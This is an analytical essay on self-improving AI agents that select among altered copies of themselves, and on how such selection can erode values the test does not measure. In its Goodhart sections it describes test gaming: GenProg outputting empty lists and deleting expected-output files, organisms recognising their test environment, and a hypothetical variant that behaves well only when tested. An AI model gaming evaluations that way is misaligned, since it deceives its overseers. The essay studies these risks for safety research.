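# Selection among an agent's own modified copies, and what happens to values the test does not measure

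## How an agent can improve itself by testing altered copies

A digital agent can improve itself by selecting among modified copies of itself. A digital agent is a computer program that pursues goals by acting over many steps, such as finding and fixing software bugs. It can copy itself exactly, change the copies, run them on the same tasks and replace itself with the one that performs best. It does not need to understand why the winning change helped. Researchers already build agents that work roughly like this. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the pattern as a closed loop in which the system proposes a change, evaluates it, keeps the changes that succeed and lets the modified system take part in the next cycle.

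The method is much like breeding, which is worrying because an agent that always keeps the copy with the highest test score may be breeding itself for test scores. If it also cares about things the test does not measure, that concern would survive only by luck or because it happens to help with the test.

### Ten copies and a work test

An agent that keeps accounts for small firms might have a test of 100 bookkeeping jobs with an answer key. It might also care about warning clients when a figure looks doubtful, even if nobody asked, but the test has no item on that.

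The agent first makes ten forks, which are running copies identical to the original at the moment of copying. It then alters each fork, giving one a new search tool, another a shorter routine for checking its own work, and another different instructions about when to stop. An altered fork is called a variant, since it may now behave differently from the original. All ten variants take the work test. Their score is the proxy, the measurement the agent uses to rank them as a substitute for what it wants. The agent keeps the highest-scoring variant and deletes the other nine, and the survivor makes the next ten forks. One cycle of copying, altering, testing and keeping is a round.

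Suppose the original scored 78, the ten variants average 76, and the variant with the shorter checking routine scores highest, at 84. Part of that 84 may reflect real skill, and part may come from luck in the run or from an error in the answer key that the variant's habits happen to match. When someone uses a proxy to choose, the gap that opens between the proxy and the goal is called the Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Warning clients is an unmeasured value, something the agent cares about that does not enter the proxy. If the shorter routine also makes the variant less likely to notice doubtful figures, the score would not show it.

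Heritability is the share of a difference between variants that passes to their descendants, and it determines how much of the winner's eight-point lead lasts. If the winner's descendants lead an average variant's descendants by four points on a fresh test, the heritability of the lead is one half. Heritability can be below one even when the copying is perfect, because part of the lead may come from luck on the first test, which copies don't inherit.

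The selector, which applies the rule for keeping and deleting copies, may be a fixed test, an outside party such as the agent's owner, or the current version of the agent. In the simplest form of the example, it is a fixed test. If the surviving variant becomes the selector instead, then the selector changes from round to round too.

The agent can also choose whether to delete the variants that lose. It could keep its founder, the original unmodified version, to compare with later winners or to restore. It could also archive earlier variants and make new ones from any of them. Or it could relax the selection rule. If only one variant in ten survives, a variant that spends effort on warning clients and scores one point below the winner is deleted. A rule that kept every variant within three points of the best would leave some slack, meaning room for traits that lower the proxy score without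 getting the variant eliminated.

Current systems make these choices differently. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent whose "genome" consists of editable files, including prompts and procedures. In each cycle, a meta agent (a model whose job is to improve the system) reads the records of recent runs and proposes a single bounded edit, along with its evidence and a prediction of what the edit will fix. A program that the edit cannot change then grades the candidate on two sets of tasks, one of which is not used in the search for improvements. The candidate passes only if its score drops by no more than 0.03 on either set and its cost stays within 1.5 times that of the version in use. A human must review any gain larger than 0.3, which makes sense if a gain that large is more often a sign of a faulty test than of a better agent. Every accepted change can be reversed, whereas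 the accounting agent cannot restore the nine losing copies after deleting them.

### Why an agent would test a change and not prove it

Trial is a crude method, and an agent with a better one would presumably use it. The best-known alternative is proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved the rewrite useful. The program starts with axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, the available information about its environment, and a utility function, such as the expected sum of its rewards over the rest of its life. A proof searcher inside the program looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now yields higher utility than leaving the program unchanged. An unchanged program could still find other rewrites later, and the comparison includes these, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile.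 Schmidhuber therefore calls such a change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function.

The drawback is that few changes qualify. In any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved, so, as Schmidhuber says, even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. A realistic machine must also ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory.

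Practical agents have difficulty proving that a change will help well before Gödel's theorem becomes the obstacle. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider a coding agent that gains extra tools. Whether the tools help depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. They conclude that proof is not feasible without restrictive assumptions, so their system measures each altered coding agent on benchmarks instead. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar approach across the wider field, where working systems rely on feedback from running the code when such proofs are unavailable. The accounting agent likewise cannot deduce from its own source code whether a shorter checking routine will help, but it can learn a good deal by trying one on 100 jobs.

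Testing lets in errors that a valid proof from true axioms would exclude, such as lucky runs, mistakes in the answer key, and test jobs that do not resemble real work. Proof does not solve the separate problem of omission. A Gödel machine proves that a rewrite raises its utility function, but whatever its designers left out of that function has no more protection than warnings to clients have in the work test. The designers could in principle include everything they care about in the function, if they knew how. With a test, someone must also be able to run it and score it in a reasonable time.

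### Where the parts of the argument come from

Several authors supplied the pieces, mostly while writing about something other than a single agent and its own variants.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom expresses the fear that competition strips out what we value. He imagines uploads, human minds transferred to software, losing consciousness or play because rivals without these traits work more efficiently. His scenarios involve selection among agents that compete for resources. He presents them as possibilities that should shake our confidence in progress, but doesn't claim that they will happen. In a footnote to a later revision, he comes closer to the case of a single agent and suggests an early arrangement similar to the stored founder. An upload could appoint a copy of itself as overseer, with authority to reverse the upload's self-modifications within some interval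 if the copy judges them to be for the worse.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes an earlier, closely related procedure. Emulations are software models of particular human brains, and Shulman considered how they or their owners might raise their productivity. One way would be to teach thousands or millions of copies using different educational techniques, test them, build the template for the next "generation" from the best performers, and delete the rest to free up computing power. Another would be to alter the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most such alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive, so he thought deletion was essential. He also discussed the concern that copies with different experiences would develop different values, and proposed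 that copies might consent to deletion after a limited time to prevent this. The accounting agent in the example deletes copies only to remove poor performers, not to keep values fixed.

The term "slack" comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who defined it as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. The definition applies to money, time and attention as well as to evolution. A later defence of it, *another look at slack*, explains "binding" with the old quip about a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law constrains the rich but does not bind them, because they would sleep at home anyway. An agent can gain slack when a constraint disappears, or when it acquires a buffer against the constraint or finds a way around it. The number of constraints matters less than how they interact, and one tight constraint can leave very little slack. The accounting agent's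 variants, for example, face only one rule, which is to finish first, and it binds nearly everything they do.

Scott Alexander applied the idea to evolution in his essay *Studies On Slack*, where he credits Mowshowitz with the term and the concept. Alexander imagines eyeless animals that must evolve three parts of an eye in order. An animal needs 1% more food for each part it has, and the parts are useless until all three are in place. Under perfect competition, the first animal with one part is slightly less fit than its neighbours, so its line always dies out and eyes never appear. Under weaker competition, some animals carry the useless part long enough for a descendant to add the next. Alexander does not recommend removing competition altogether, because then even a complete eye would fail to spread.

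His example differs from the accounting agent's case because the eye eventually improves fitness, so slack helps in the long run, whereas warning clients may never raise a score on the work test, however many rounds the habit survives. The agent wants room for the habit anyway, and the argument that slack produces better competitors would not justify that.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the pieces give four premises and a conclusion.

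1. Variants differ from one another, and some of the differences affect what the agent values. This needs evidence that alterations reach conduct outside the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine and some other current systems leave the language model fixed and edit only the code, tools and instructions around it, and it is not obvious that such edits shift anything one would call a value. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* uses a design suited to the question: its experiments hold the editor and the editing procedure fixed, so as to isolate changes in the selected program and in its authorisation behaviour (roughly, whether it stays within its permissions).

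2. Descendants inherit the differences. For the code itself this is easy to grant, and Bostrom expected error-correcting methods to make copying mistakes negligible. Traits and scores need measurement, because later alterations can undo a trait and part of any winning score is luck. The relevant evidence would come from testing the same variant repeatedly and then testing its descendants. There is a further complication, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* raises: the best current agent is not necessarily the one most able to produce strong descendants.

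3. The selector keeps or deletes variants by their proxy score. Whether this holds depends on how someone has built the system, and some designs reject it. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) presents a system called ELITE, which makes several altered versions of one parent, inspects their code and merges compatible parts into a single descendant. Results on downstream tasks, the tasks the agent is ultimately for, play no role in what it carries forward. In *SelfSearch* (2026) an agent edits a copy of itself using records of its earlier self-modifications, again without scores from downstream tasks. Some judgement still settles what passes on in both designs, and that judgement can have gaps of its own, but they need not be the gaps of a test score.

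4. The proxy leaves out some of what the agent cares about. Here the support comes mostly from reasoning about tests. Some conduct shows only over years, or only when nobody is scoring it, and some values are hard to state precisely enough to mark. The obvious reply is that the agent should add the missing items, and for warnings to clients it could. It would then have a measured value in place of an unmeasured one, exposed to whatever errors the new items contain. It would also have to notice the omission first.

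5. Therefore the procedure gives the omitted values no protection of their own.

The conclusion does not imply that an unprotected value will be lost. If variants that look out for doubtful figures also make fewer mistakes on the 100 jobs, the work test would favour the habit of warning clients without measuring it. If the habit made no difference to the score, its survival would depend on chance and on which other traits the top scorer happened to have. Keeping the top scorer works steadily against the habit only if the habit lowers the score, for example because each warning takes time away from the next job. The four premises alone do not settle which case applies, which depends on the agent's values, its test and the alterations it tries.

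## When keeping the best copy counts as Darwinian selection

The first three premises follow a set of conditions that biologists use to decide when natural selection takes place. "Darwinian" is only a metaphor here unless the accounting agent's procedure meets those conditions. If it does, what biologists know about selection applies to it, including the ways traits can disappear for no good reason.

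### Lewontin's conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote the best-known version of the recipe in 1970 and reworded it in 1980. The later version has three conditions:

- Variation: members of a population differ in their traits.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- Differential reproduction: different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

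The 1970 wording required fitness itself, roughly an individual's success in leaving offspring, to be heritable. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains why this is too strict in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring individuals have.

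The accounting agent's first round meets all three conditions. The ten variants differ because the agent altered them. The winner's copies inherit its exact code, so they keep the shorter checking routine until a later alteration removes it. One variant leaves ten offspring, while the other nine leave none.

Godfrey-Smith adds that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait help to explain why some individuals leave more offspring. Suppose the winning variant no longer warns clients. It may have won because skipping the warnings saves time, in which case selection acted against warning. It may instead have won because it had a better search tool, and stopped warning clients because of an unrelated edit. Selection then favoured the tool, and the loss of warnings was a side effect. Or the variant may have won by luck, in which case biologists would call the loss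 drift.

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee that the average will rise. Biologists often measure heritability as the slope of the line that best predicts offspring from parents, but the offspring's average also depends on the line's intercept. Godfrey-Smith borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealthier individuals have more offspring and wealth has a heritability of 0.74. But children tend to be poorer than their parents, which exactly cancels the effect of selection, so the population never changes.

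The same could happen to the accounting agent. Its winner scored 84 against an average of 76. If half of that lead is heritable, exact copies of the winner would average 80 on a fresh test. But the agent alters the copies before testing them, and the first set of alterations seems to have lowered scores by about two points on average. If the next set also lowers them by two points, the new variants will average 78. If it lowers them by four, the new variants will average 76, and the round will have produced no gain even though selection and heredity both occurred.

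### One survivor per round

Keeping only one variant may seem too drastic to count as selection in a population, since no population is left at the end of each round. Godfrey-Smith treats a related case, pure culling, as part of natural selection but not enough by itself. In pure culling, some types die faster than others and nobody reproduces. The accounting agent goes beyond culling because the survivor of each round makes ten new forks, except after the last round, when it goes to work instead.

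When only one copy survives, heredity is harder to observe because the losers have no descendants to compare with the winner's. Godfrey-Smith's measure allows for this by using the average offspring that an individual has or would have had. The agent could estimate the missing averages by letting a few losers make altered copies and testing those before it deletes the whole group.

Keeping only one survivor also removes the variation among the copies. The ten new forks are identical, so the next round can select only among new alterations. If a losing variant had a useful search tool, the tool is lost until someone reinvents it.

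### A matter of degree

Lewontin's conditions classify a population as either Darwinian or not. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith instead compared populations along several dimensions, with clear cases of Darwinian evolution at one end and marginal cases at the other. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich apply this scheme to AI and give special weight to a further dimension, how much an intelligent agent directs the process. The accounting agent is closer to the clear cases on some dimensions and closer to the marginal cases on others.

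| Dimension | Clear Darwinian case | Accounting agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Exact; variation comes from deliberate alterations |
| Effect of small changes | Usually small | Unpredictable; one bad line can stop the program |
| Reason for success | The individual's own traits | Its own traits, plus luck on the test |
| Line of descent | Traits come from parents | Traits come from one parent, unless the agent merges variants |
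| Foresight | None | The agent chooses the alterations, and someone chooses the test |

The procedure is therefore Darwinian by Lewontin's standard, but it differs noticeably from the clear cases. How much it differs depends mostly on the last row of the table. The accounting agent is an invented example and too simple to show how much foresight contributes in practice, so a working system gives better evidence.

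### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues improves coding agents and, unlike the accounting agent, keeps more than just the winner. Each cycle has five steps.

1. Archive. The system keeps a store of agents, which at the start contains only one.

2. Choice of parent. The system draws a parent at random, with a weight of σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c). Here *s* is the agent's score as a fraction of tasks solved, *c* is the number of its children, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Among agents without children, one that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%. Having one child halves an agent's weight, which gives less-used agents a turn.

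3. Edit. A language model usually reads the record of one task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.

4. Test. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.

5. Admission. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It does not need a high score.

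Over 80 cycles, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The rules for choosing parents and admitting children did not change.

All of Lewontin's conditions hold here, but selection on the score acts mainly through which agents are chosen as parents. An agent that scores poorly stays in the archive and can still have descendants, though it rarely will. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep such agents available because one that looks mediocre now may carry a feature that becomes useful many edits later.

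### How well the edits hit their targets

An agent's score might rise because its edits repair the failures that prompted them, or because the edits are undirected and selection keeps the ones that happen to work. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs to distinguish these explanations. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who asked whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or beforehand. The Darwin Gödel Machine usually picks the failed task that prompts an edit at random from all the parent's failures. If the choice matters, the child should repair that task more often than the parent's other failures.

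In the logs, edits were no more likely to repair the failure that prompted them than other failures. The logs cover six runs, four of them with part of the system removed, and contain 145 eligible edits, meaning that a single failed task prompted the edit, the child worked, and the child attempted the same task. Twelve of these edits repaired their target, whereas 16.4 would be expected if the choice of target made no difference. The repair rate was 8.3% for targets and 11.6% for other failures, a gap that chance could easily produce. Rong He estimates that the test had a 96% chance of detecting an advantage of ten percentage points but only a 72% chance of detecting one of six, so it may have missed a modest effect. The edits may still have been useful, because the system requests general improvements, and an edit that helped with every failure equally would show no special effect on its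 target.

However, the edits do seem to have mixed effects, and they gave selection ample heritable variation to act on. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6 of the 58 tasks that parent and child had both attempted. The average gain was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The slope relating children's scores to parents' scores was 0.65, so when two parents differed by ten points, their children differed by about six and a half on average.

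Rong He then simulated the run 2,000 times with edits whose true effects averaged zero, using the system's own rules for choosing parents and admitting children. The median best score in the archive was 0.51, and the real run reached 0.50. Another real run also had one survivor at a time but no selection on score, because each working child replaced its parent whatever its score. That run hardly improved, starting at 0.20 and reaching at best 0.233 in 80 attempts.

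The match is limited evidence because the simulation used the spread of the edits, the noise and the share of working children from the same runs it then reproduced. Its results also varied widely, with nine in ten simulated runs ending between 0.37 and 0.65. Rong He calls the simulation a sufficiency check. It shows that selection among edits with no average benefit could have produced the rise, but other mechanisms could have too.

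Under other conditions, edits can fix the failures they target. In a controlled experiment, the small open model Qwen3-4B revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. Fourteen of 27 revisions repaired that failure, against 7.6 expected by chance. In a second experiment, showing the model the target failure instead of a similar one raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the gain was 7 points and not statistically significant. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that writes the code sees only the proposal, never the failed task, which may partly explain the difference.

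### Designed variation

The accounting agent's procedure can fit Darwin's theory even though someone chose its alterations for a reason and nobody chooses mutations in nature. Godfrey-Smith does not include randomness among the conditions for selection, and he says that selection can act on variation already directed towards improvement. He adds that selection may then explain less of the outcome. This seems right, so the objection that the alterations are not random is about how much selection contributes in a given system.

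Selection contributes very little in *SelfSearch*. Two lines of agents edit themselves for ten generations, and each new version automatically replaces the last, with no benchmark scores to guide the search. *SelfSearch* reports that the average of the two final agents beat the original in all six combinations of model and benchmark. One agent went from 43.8% to 55.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line. The smallest average gain, from 75.0% to 76.2% on 120 coding tasks, amounts to between one and two tasks, and one of the twelve individual results was worse than the original's. Still, the overall pattern would be unlikely if the edits helped and harmed equally.

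*SelfSearch* uses much newer language models than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, so perhaps selection matters less when the editor is better. The two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure. If the trend is real, selection on a flawed score is less of a worry, but the values the score omits are not necessarily safer. An editor trying to make bookkeeping faster may remove the warnings itself, before any test.

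### Breeding and natural selection

Dan Hendrycks used Lewontin's conditions differently in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), arguing that competition among developers will subject AI systems to natural selection and tend to make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI systems can meet the conditions without becoming selfish. Dogs meet them too, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* contrasts breeding, where humans set the criteria, with ferality, where animals or programs escape that control.

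An agent that selects among its own variants does not fit neatly into either category, because the process is not wild but may not involve a human choosing. Boudry and Friederich expect an intelligent, self-improving AI to direct its own evolution by explicit criteria, and see no reason why this would be blinder than human breeding.

Boudry and Friederich's argument works well against the prediction of selfishness. Nothing in the bookkeeping test favours variants that seek power or resist deletion, and calling the procedure Darwinian gives no reason to expect them. The argument works less well against the loss of unmeasured values, because breeders also lose traits they don't measure. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters", and they mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant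 gene. A breeder who checks only size and yield would not detect the poison.

AI may offer a milder example. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that selection for usefulness does not produce a desire to dominate, but argues that it makes AI systems sycophantic, so that they confirm users' unrealistic beliefs. Few developers would want this. The Darwin Gödel Machine also once gamed a test that its designers had set. A selector that controls reproduction controls the outcome only as far as it can see what it is choosing.

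It therefore matters more whether the accounting agent looks beyond the score than whether it counts as a breeder. A breeder can inspect the animals, remember what the breed was like and reject a winner that seems wrong. An agent that always keeps the top scorer gives up these advantages, however intelligent it is.

### Whether useful alterations are too rare

Selecting among modified copies yields an improvement only if some of them are better than the original. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), imagines a society of brain emulations and doubts that altering them would yield large improvements. Brains are complex and people understand them poorly, so most changes to an emulated brain would probably do harm.

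Selection can tolerate many harmful alterations if it deletes the failures, as Shulman's procedure does. If one alteration in a thousand helps, an agent that tries 3,000 has about a 95% chance that at least one of them helps. Brains are also tougher than the objection suggests, as some people function well after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain. The main difficulty is recognising the helpful alteration. When a small improvement is mixed in with thousands of useless changes and test results depend partly on luck, the top-scoring copy will often be one with a useless change and a lucky result.

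Software agents have been easier to modify so far. When the Darwin Gödel Machine edited itself on SWE-bench, 49% of the attempts produced a working agent. In Rong He's first controlled experiment, revising a sound set of instructions lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 19 percentage points on average, but 4 of the 27 revised versions still scored higher than the original. A selector would have kept one of those four and avoided the average loss. However, these edits changed only the code or instructions around a fixed language model, so they are weak evidence about changes to an emulated brain or to a model's own weights. Hanson's view may hold for minds but not for the agents that people are building now.

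### Selection among the cells of one body

Selection can happen within a single individual, as it does in the human body during an infection. B cells, the cells that make antibodies, multiply in the lymph nodes while their antibody genes mutate unusually fast. The cells compete for fragments of the pathogen and for survival signals from other immune cells. Those whose antibodies bind more tightly tend to divide again, and many of the others die. Within weeks, the body is making far better antibodies than it did at the start.

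This is close to what the accounting agent does. The body supplies the variation and the test, and it benefits from the antibodies that pass. This test has a gap too, because a mutation that makes an antibody bind more tightly to the invader may also make it bind to the body's own tissue. The immune system needs separate safeguards against this.

Cancer involves the same kind of selection without any benefit to the body. In 1976 the cancer researcher Peter Nowell described tumours as evolving populations of cells. A cell that mutates so that it ignores signals to stop dividing leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and further mutations among those descendants can make the tumour more aggressive. Chemotherapy also selects among the cells, because it kills the sensitive ones and any resistant ones can grow back.

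Most cells never start such a contest, partly because a larger individual can suppress selection among its parts. Godfrey-Smith calls this "de-Darwinization" in his 2009 book. An animal usually begins as one fertilised egg, so its cells start with nearly the same genes and have few inherited differences for selection to act on. Many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm early in development, so a liver cell that outgrows its neighbours still leaves no descendants in the next generation of animals. A cell's fate depends largely on its position in the body and the signals it receives, and much less on any advantage of its own. Controls on cell division and the self-destruction of damaged cells also help to limit competition among cells during the animal's life.

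The accounting agent begins each round with identical copies of one ancestor, much as an animal's body does. It then deliberately varies the copies and makes the most successful one the parent of the next round's copies. In animals, the separation of egg and sperm cells from the rest of the body prevents this second step. The agent could imitate that separation by making every new variant from its stored founder. Selection would then start afresh each round and could not wear away a value over many rounds, but the agent could no longer build one improvement on another.

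## What one round of selection does to the gap between score and goal

Even if an agent makes every variant from its stored founder, it still selects once per round, and one round is enough to create a gap between the score and the agent's goal. A short calculation gives the size of that gap.

### The best of 100 variants

Let a variant's score be P = T + E, where T is how well the variant does what the agent wants and E is everything else that affects the score, such as luck, mistakes in the answer key and tricks that work only on the test. Suppose T and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so 0 represents the average variant. The agent makes 100 variants and keeps the one with the highest P.

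1. Variances of independent quantities add, so P is normal with variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. If a single draw falls below v with probability F(v), all 100 fall below v with probability F(v)^100. The highest draw therefore has the density 100 F(v)^99 f(v), where f is the bell curve, and averaging v over that density gives 2.51.
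3. The winner's score therefore averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55.
4. T and E contribute to P in exactly the same way, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's T averages about 1.77.

The winner is well above average at what the agent wants, but its lead in T is only half its lead in score. An agent that could rank variants by T directly would have reached 2.51. The share is half because T and E have equal spreads. In general, T's share of the winner's lead in score is the variance of T divided by the variance of P, so if E had three times the standard deviation of T, only a tenth of that lead would come from T.

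Some of E persists on a fresh test, because the winner's copies inherit any habit that matches mistakes in the answer key. A lead can therefore be highly heritable even when little of it is T.

The habit of warning clients belongs to T, because the agent wants it, but it never enters the score. T and E are therefore no longer independent, and it is easier to follow the habit by itself. If its strength and the score are jointly normal with correlation ρ, keeping the highest-scoring of 100 variants shifts the habit by an average of 2.51ρ of its own standard deviations. When ρ is zero, the average shift is zero, although a particular winner may warn clients much more or much less than the original did. If warnings take time and this lowers the score enough to make ρ −0.2, the habit weakens by an average of half a standard deviation in one round, and further rounds add to the loss. With ten variants,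 the factor is 1.54 and the average loss in one round is 0.3 standard deviations.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the gap between the winner's score and its real worth the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They considered someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the winning estimate will be too high on average.

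Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than that option's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

The curse is worst when all the options are equally good, because the winner's whole lead is then due to error. In Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reprints, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and 1.54 with ten. The accounting agent's ten variants averaged 76 on 100 jobs. If each job is an independent trial, luck gives a score near 76 a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so the top score among ten equally skilled variants would average between 82 and 83. The actual winner scored 84, which is weak evidence that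 it is better than the others. The standard deviation would be somewhat smaller if some jobs were easy for every variant and others hard.

*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) breaks this kind of lead into the amount each step adds when the candidates are equally good. In the work test, each job is a step. Another job raises the expected top score most when the variants are tied, because any of them may pull ahead, and hardly at all when one is far in front. The total lead grows more slowly than the number of jobs, so luck affects the percentage score less in a longer test, and a test of 400 jobs would halve its effect.

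Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though by less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, they reported an average disappointment of 0.22, then corrected it to 0.54 after a reader's query exposed an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler 2007). With these three options, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time.

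Errors that affect all variants equally do less damage. If a mistake in the answer key lowers every variant's score by one point, the ranking stays the same.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls high scores back towards the average. When T and E have equal spreads, the agent should halve the winner's lead over the average. This gives it a more accurate estimate of its gain, but the same variant still wins if the test measures every variant equally well. The choice can change when some scores are less precise than others, as when one variant solves 9 jobs out of 10 and another solves 84 out of 100. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior. The accounting agent could estimate one from earlier rounds, if its new alterations resemble the old ones.

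### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Independent errors are only one way for a proxy to go wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects, and the accounting agent could encounter all four.

The calculation above shows the regressional effect. Anyone who selects on T + E selects partly on E, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure avoids this. This effect is also the most manageable, because the winner is still better than average and an agent with a good prior can estimate how much to discount the score.

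In the extremal effect, selection pushes variants into a range where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it used to. Suppose three of the 100 answers in the key are wrong. A perfect bookkeeper then scores 97, and a variant can score higher only by reproducing at least one of the mistakes. Among variants that score between 70 and 85, a higher score is good evidence of better bookkeeping, and nothing in their results would reveal that this stops being true above 97. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal effect harder to anticipate.

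*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a real example from automated program repair. GenProg fixes faulty software by altering it repeatedly and breeding from the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as being in order. The people who wrote the tests had in mind programs that return all the numbers they receive, and for those programs, ordered output does mean that the numbers have been sorted.

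The causal effect comes from intervening, so the accounting agent risks it when it alters its forks, before it selects any. Suppose the work test gives marks for showing working because careful bookkeepers tend to show it. An edit that makes a variant show more working will raise its marks without making it more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with programs that score a language model's answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring program may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better.

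The adversarial effect involves another party with its own goals. For example, a variant that wanted to survive could recognise the work test and behave well only while taking it. Selection can produce a similar result in programs that have no goals. In a second GenProg experiment, one version deleted the files that held the correct outputs, after which that version and every version competing with it got perfect scores.

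Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving faster reproduction. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates later rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop reproducing. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up reproduction only some of the time, so some still passed the test. He succeeded when he tracked reproduction rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

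### Why rare, large errors matter

In the calculation for 100 variants, testing more variants always raises the winner's average T. It would be 2.29 with 1,000 variants, compared with 1.77 with 100. This depends on very large errors being very rare.

Suppose instead that one variant in 1,000 triggers a scoring bug that is unrelated to T and raises the score more than any amount of skill could. With ten variants, the bug seldom appears, and the winner's T averages 1.08. With 100 variants, the average rises to 1.61. With 1,000 variants, a variant with the bug wins 63% of the time, and the average falls to 0.97.

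Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of this kind. They look at the average T of variants that score at least t, and let t grow without limit, which is much like keeping the best of more and more variants. T and E must be independent and T must have a finite mean. They then give conditions for two opposite outcomes:

- The gain in T vanishes if E is subexponential and T has a sufficiently lighter tail. Subexponential means that Pr(E₁ + E₂ > x) / Pr(E > x) approaches 2 as x grows, where E₁ and E₂ are independent errors with the same distribution as E. The condition on T is that t^p Pr(T > t) / Pr(E > t) approaches 0 for some p > 1. The average T of the selected variants then approaches the average T of all variants.
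- The gain in T grows without limit if Pr(E > t + 1) / Pr(E > t) approaches 0 and T has no upper bound.

Power-law and lognormal errors are subexponential, so when two of them have a very large sum, one of them is almost always huge. Similarly, a huge score almost always comes from a huge E and an ordinary T. Normal errors meet the condition for unlimited gains, while exponential errors meet neither condition. If T is standard normal and E is exponential with mean 1, the selected variants' average T rises towards a limit of 1.

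Kwa and colleagues call the vanishing gain "catastrophic", although the agent ends up no worse off than if it had kept a variant at random. In a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an informal version of the argument, the writers explain that they wanted to show that selection can fail even when the error is unrelated to the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a stronger conclusion for errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the top scores, the score and the goal are then negatively correlated, so variants with higher scores tend to do worse on the goal.

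The accounting agent's work test is safe from this failure because no score can exceed 100, and heavy tails require scores with no limit, or at least a very wide range. If the agent instead ranked variants by the fees they earned, one variant that billed clients twice might beat every honest one.

Even when the error has light tails, stricter selection may not keep raising T if the error depends on T. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which T is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of T. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for variants with T between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Nearly all the very high scores then come from middling variants with large errors, and the average T among them cannot go above 1 however strict the selection. Some dependence seems likely in practice, because one alteration can change both skill and error, as a shorter checking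 routine might.

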